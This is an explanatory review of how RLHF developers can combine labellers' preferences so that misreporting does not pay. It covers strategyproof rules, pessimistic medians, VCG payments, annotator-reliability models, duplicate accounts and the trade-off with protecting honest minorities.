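Strategyproof rules don't have to be dictatorships if the model answers many separate questions. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) keep the linear rewards but reduce each labeller's preferences to one vote, for A or B, on every question the deployed model will face. The more votes A has, the more often the model chooses A. Labellers gain nothing by exaggerating because the strength of a preference doesn't count. One such rule answers each question as a randomly chosen labeller would, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can match or nearly match the rule's average effect.

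Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF on pooled answers becomes strategyproof if every labeller always answers the same question the same way. This does not contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, because the two papers study different methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse methods that estimate how strongly each person feels and then maximize the total, whereas the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues chooses between answers with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reproduce the labellers' vote shares on average. The strategyproofness result does not cover further training that pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, and it assumes that training and deployment involve the same mix of questions.

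Ignoring the strength of people's preferences can badly harm a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose 90 people each gain 1 if the model chooses A over B, and ten people each lose 100. Choosing A reduces total welfare by 910, but a randomly chosen labeller picks A 90% of the time, so letting that labeller decide is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that choosing a labeller at random to decide cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible welfare.

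The loss was limited in their four datasets of real choices because none contained such an intense minority. The datasets covered kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language-model answers (from 2,387 annotators). The experiments measured the loss from strategyproofness when people answer honestly, but did not test whether real annotators misreport.

### The pessimistic median

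Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by restricting the problem. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each labeller's answers, which gives an estimate of his feature weights.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set that contains his reported weights with high probability.
3. Take one point from each set and compute the median of each coordinate. Do this for every possible choice of points, and collect the results in a set 𝒞.
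4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable weights in 𝒞, and return the policy with the highest score.

With probability at least 1 − δ, labeller i can gain at most order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting, where d is the number of features and κᵢ is small if his comparisons cover every possible policy well. The protection is only approximate because errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median. With exact knowledge of the reported weights, lying would gain nothing.

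The guarantee assumes that the average feature values policies can achieve form a hyperrectangle (a box in d dimensions), so the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending only on the sign of that feature's median weight, and a labeller cannot gain by misreporting the sign of his own weight. The example with outputs a and b breaks this assumption because getting more of the first feature means getting less of the second. Labeller 1 therefore gains by pretending to dislike the second. Language model outputs involve many such trade-offs, for instance between brevity and detail.

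If everyone answers honestly, the stated bound on the loss of average reward is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac dk} + k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

up to logarithms, where κ* measures how well the data cover the best policy. With 100 labellers, ten features and κ* = 1, the first term is 0.32. Reducing the second to 0.1 would take ten million comparisons from each labeller, ignoring constants.

The first term also relies on a lemma that holds only under the unstated assumption that the median and mean preferences coincide. Suppose there is one feature, which 60% of labellers weight at +1 and 40% at −3. The mean weight is −0.6, so average welfare is highest when the feature is at its minimum. But with many labellers the median is +1, so the algorithm sets the feature to its maximum, and adding more labellers does not correct this.

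### Paying for honest reports

With payments, a developer can maximize total welfare and still make truthful reporting each labeller's best strategy. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) argues that without payments this is impossible in most circumstances. The standard solution, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each participant for the loss his report causes the others. In the example with outputs a and b, labeller 1's lie lowers labeller 2's reward by 0.5. Labeller 1 would have to pay 0.5 to gain 0.25, so he is better off telling the truth.

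This works only if participants can pay, if they value money and model behaviour on a common scale, and if the developer can find the best policy both with and without each participant. It does not prevent collusion. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points to peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum, which can reward honest answers when nobody can check them. These methods pay a labeller according to how his answers relate to other people's answers or predictions. They work only if one person's honest answer helps predict another's, and they have little effect on someone who cares more about the model's behaviour than about the payment.

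### Judging annotators by their record

Developers can also keep track of who gave each answer and trust some annotators more than others. The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, gives each annotator a table of error rates, such as how often they answer B when the true answer is A. An algorithm starts with rough estimates of the true answers, for example from a majority vote. It then uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates, uses those rates to improve the estimated answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

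With two equally likely answers, an annotator who is right with probability a gets a voting weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). The weight is 2.94 at 95% accuracy and 0.41 at 60%, so one annotator with 95% accuracy outvotes seven with 60%. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.2, so the model treats each of his answers as a vote for the opposite answer. A careful attacker would therefore answer honestly on most questions to build up weight, and lie only on the topic he wants to influence.

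The model treats systematic disagreement as error. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 20% of whom belonged to a minority that held the opposite view on some questions. As the share of such questions grew, Dawid–Skene, majority voting and three other methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels. The paper's own model, also called NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group and recovered most of the minority's labels. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used relative of Dawid–Skene. But NUTMEG needs each annotator's group as an input, which an attacker could misstate, and the simulated spammers answered at random instead of working towards a goal.

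### A few trusted ratings

Methods based on agreement between raters fail when most of them are dishonest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) allows the reliable share of raters, α, to be below one half, and has the manager rate a few items personally. The goal is to find the best fraction β of all items. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are good, so they form a group containing a share α of the raters. As in list-decodable learning, at most 1/α groups can be that large, and the manager uses the personal ratings to choose which group to trust.

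Each rater sees few of the items, and two raters rarely rate the same item, so the algorithm estimates all the missing ratings at once by looking for a table in which many rows are nearly the same. It also limits how many items each rater can put in the top share, because a spammer who praised half the items would otherwise have more influence than an honest rater who praised a tenth.

To get within ε of the best average quality, the method needs on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater and 1/(βε²) from the manager, up to logarithmic factors. Neither number grows with the number of raters. With α = ½ and β = ε = 0.1, these come to 800,000 and 1,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think the first number can probably be reduced, but the second is close to the minimum.

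Without the manager's ratings and with α below one half, dishonest raters could pass as honest by copying the honest pattern of ratings and applying it to different items. However, "reliable" here means agreeing with the manager, so the method may discard the ratings of an honest group with different tastes.

### One person with many accounts

Aggregation rules that count labellers usually count accounts, so a person with several accounts is counted several times. Suppose 100 honest people report how cautious a model should be, and one person adds 20 accounts that all report the maximum. The median moves from the middle of the honest reports to about the 60th from the lowest. With 101 accounts, that person would decide the median alone. If the model instead answers each question as a randomly chosen account would, the 20 accounts decide a sixth of the answers on average.

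Reliability models can make this worse. If most answers to a set of questions come from accounts that always agree with one another, Dawid–Skene is likely to rate those accounts as accurate and the honest annotators as inaccurate.

No rule based on the reports alone can distinguish 20 accounts owned by one person from 20 like-minded people, because both groups can submit the same reports. A rule that limits the 20 accounts to the influence of one would also limit the 20 people to the influence of one. The developer needs evidence beyond the reports, such as verified identities, or has to make accounts expensive. Trusted ratings can also help by showing that a large group of accounts is wrong, but only on questions that have a right answer.

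### An attacker or an honest minority

Like the outlier filters, a rule that discounts unusual opinions can discount honest minority views along with manipulation, even when every account belongs to a different person. If a fifth of annotators consistently call a certain kind of answer harmful, they may be an organized campaign or the people such answers hurt.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested spam filters on two datasets with known spammers (19 of 123 annotators in one, 40 of 207 in the other). The filters often removed annotators who disagreed with others, rather than spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those that stood out tended to be unusually uniform rather than random. Removing the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators gave the best results. In the second dataset, no filter classified annotators more accurately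 than keeping everyone.

Researchers who apply social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences, object to treating disagreement as noise. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that this theory should inform whom developers ask, what they ask and how they combine the answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLHF already applies a voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

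The Borda rule favours compromises over polarizing answers. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Borda scores each answer by its average share of the vote against each rival. A scores 60%, but B wins with 70%, the average of 40% against A and 100% against C. The rule also rewards misreporting. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls below 60% and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats collecting preferences as an incentive-design problem.

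*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers express no stable preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine them. In its experiments on two datasets, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such a check may help against careless answers, but it can miss a committed attacker who answers consistently. Because filtering can change so many verdicts, whoever sets the filter also has considerable power over the result.

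Some researchers would protect minorities directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate policies that maximize total welfare while keeping every person above a chosen minimum, by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. An existing method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the reward of whoever is worst off. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how a labeller can exploit this method. Suppose labeller 2 now values both features equally, at ½ each. Output a then gives both labellers 0.5, while b gives labeller 1 a reward of 0.75 and labeller 2 only 0.375, so the method picks a. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, a appears to be worth nothing to him. The method then picks b because its lowest reported reward is higher, and labeller 2 ends up worse off.
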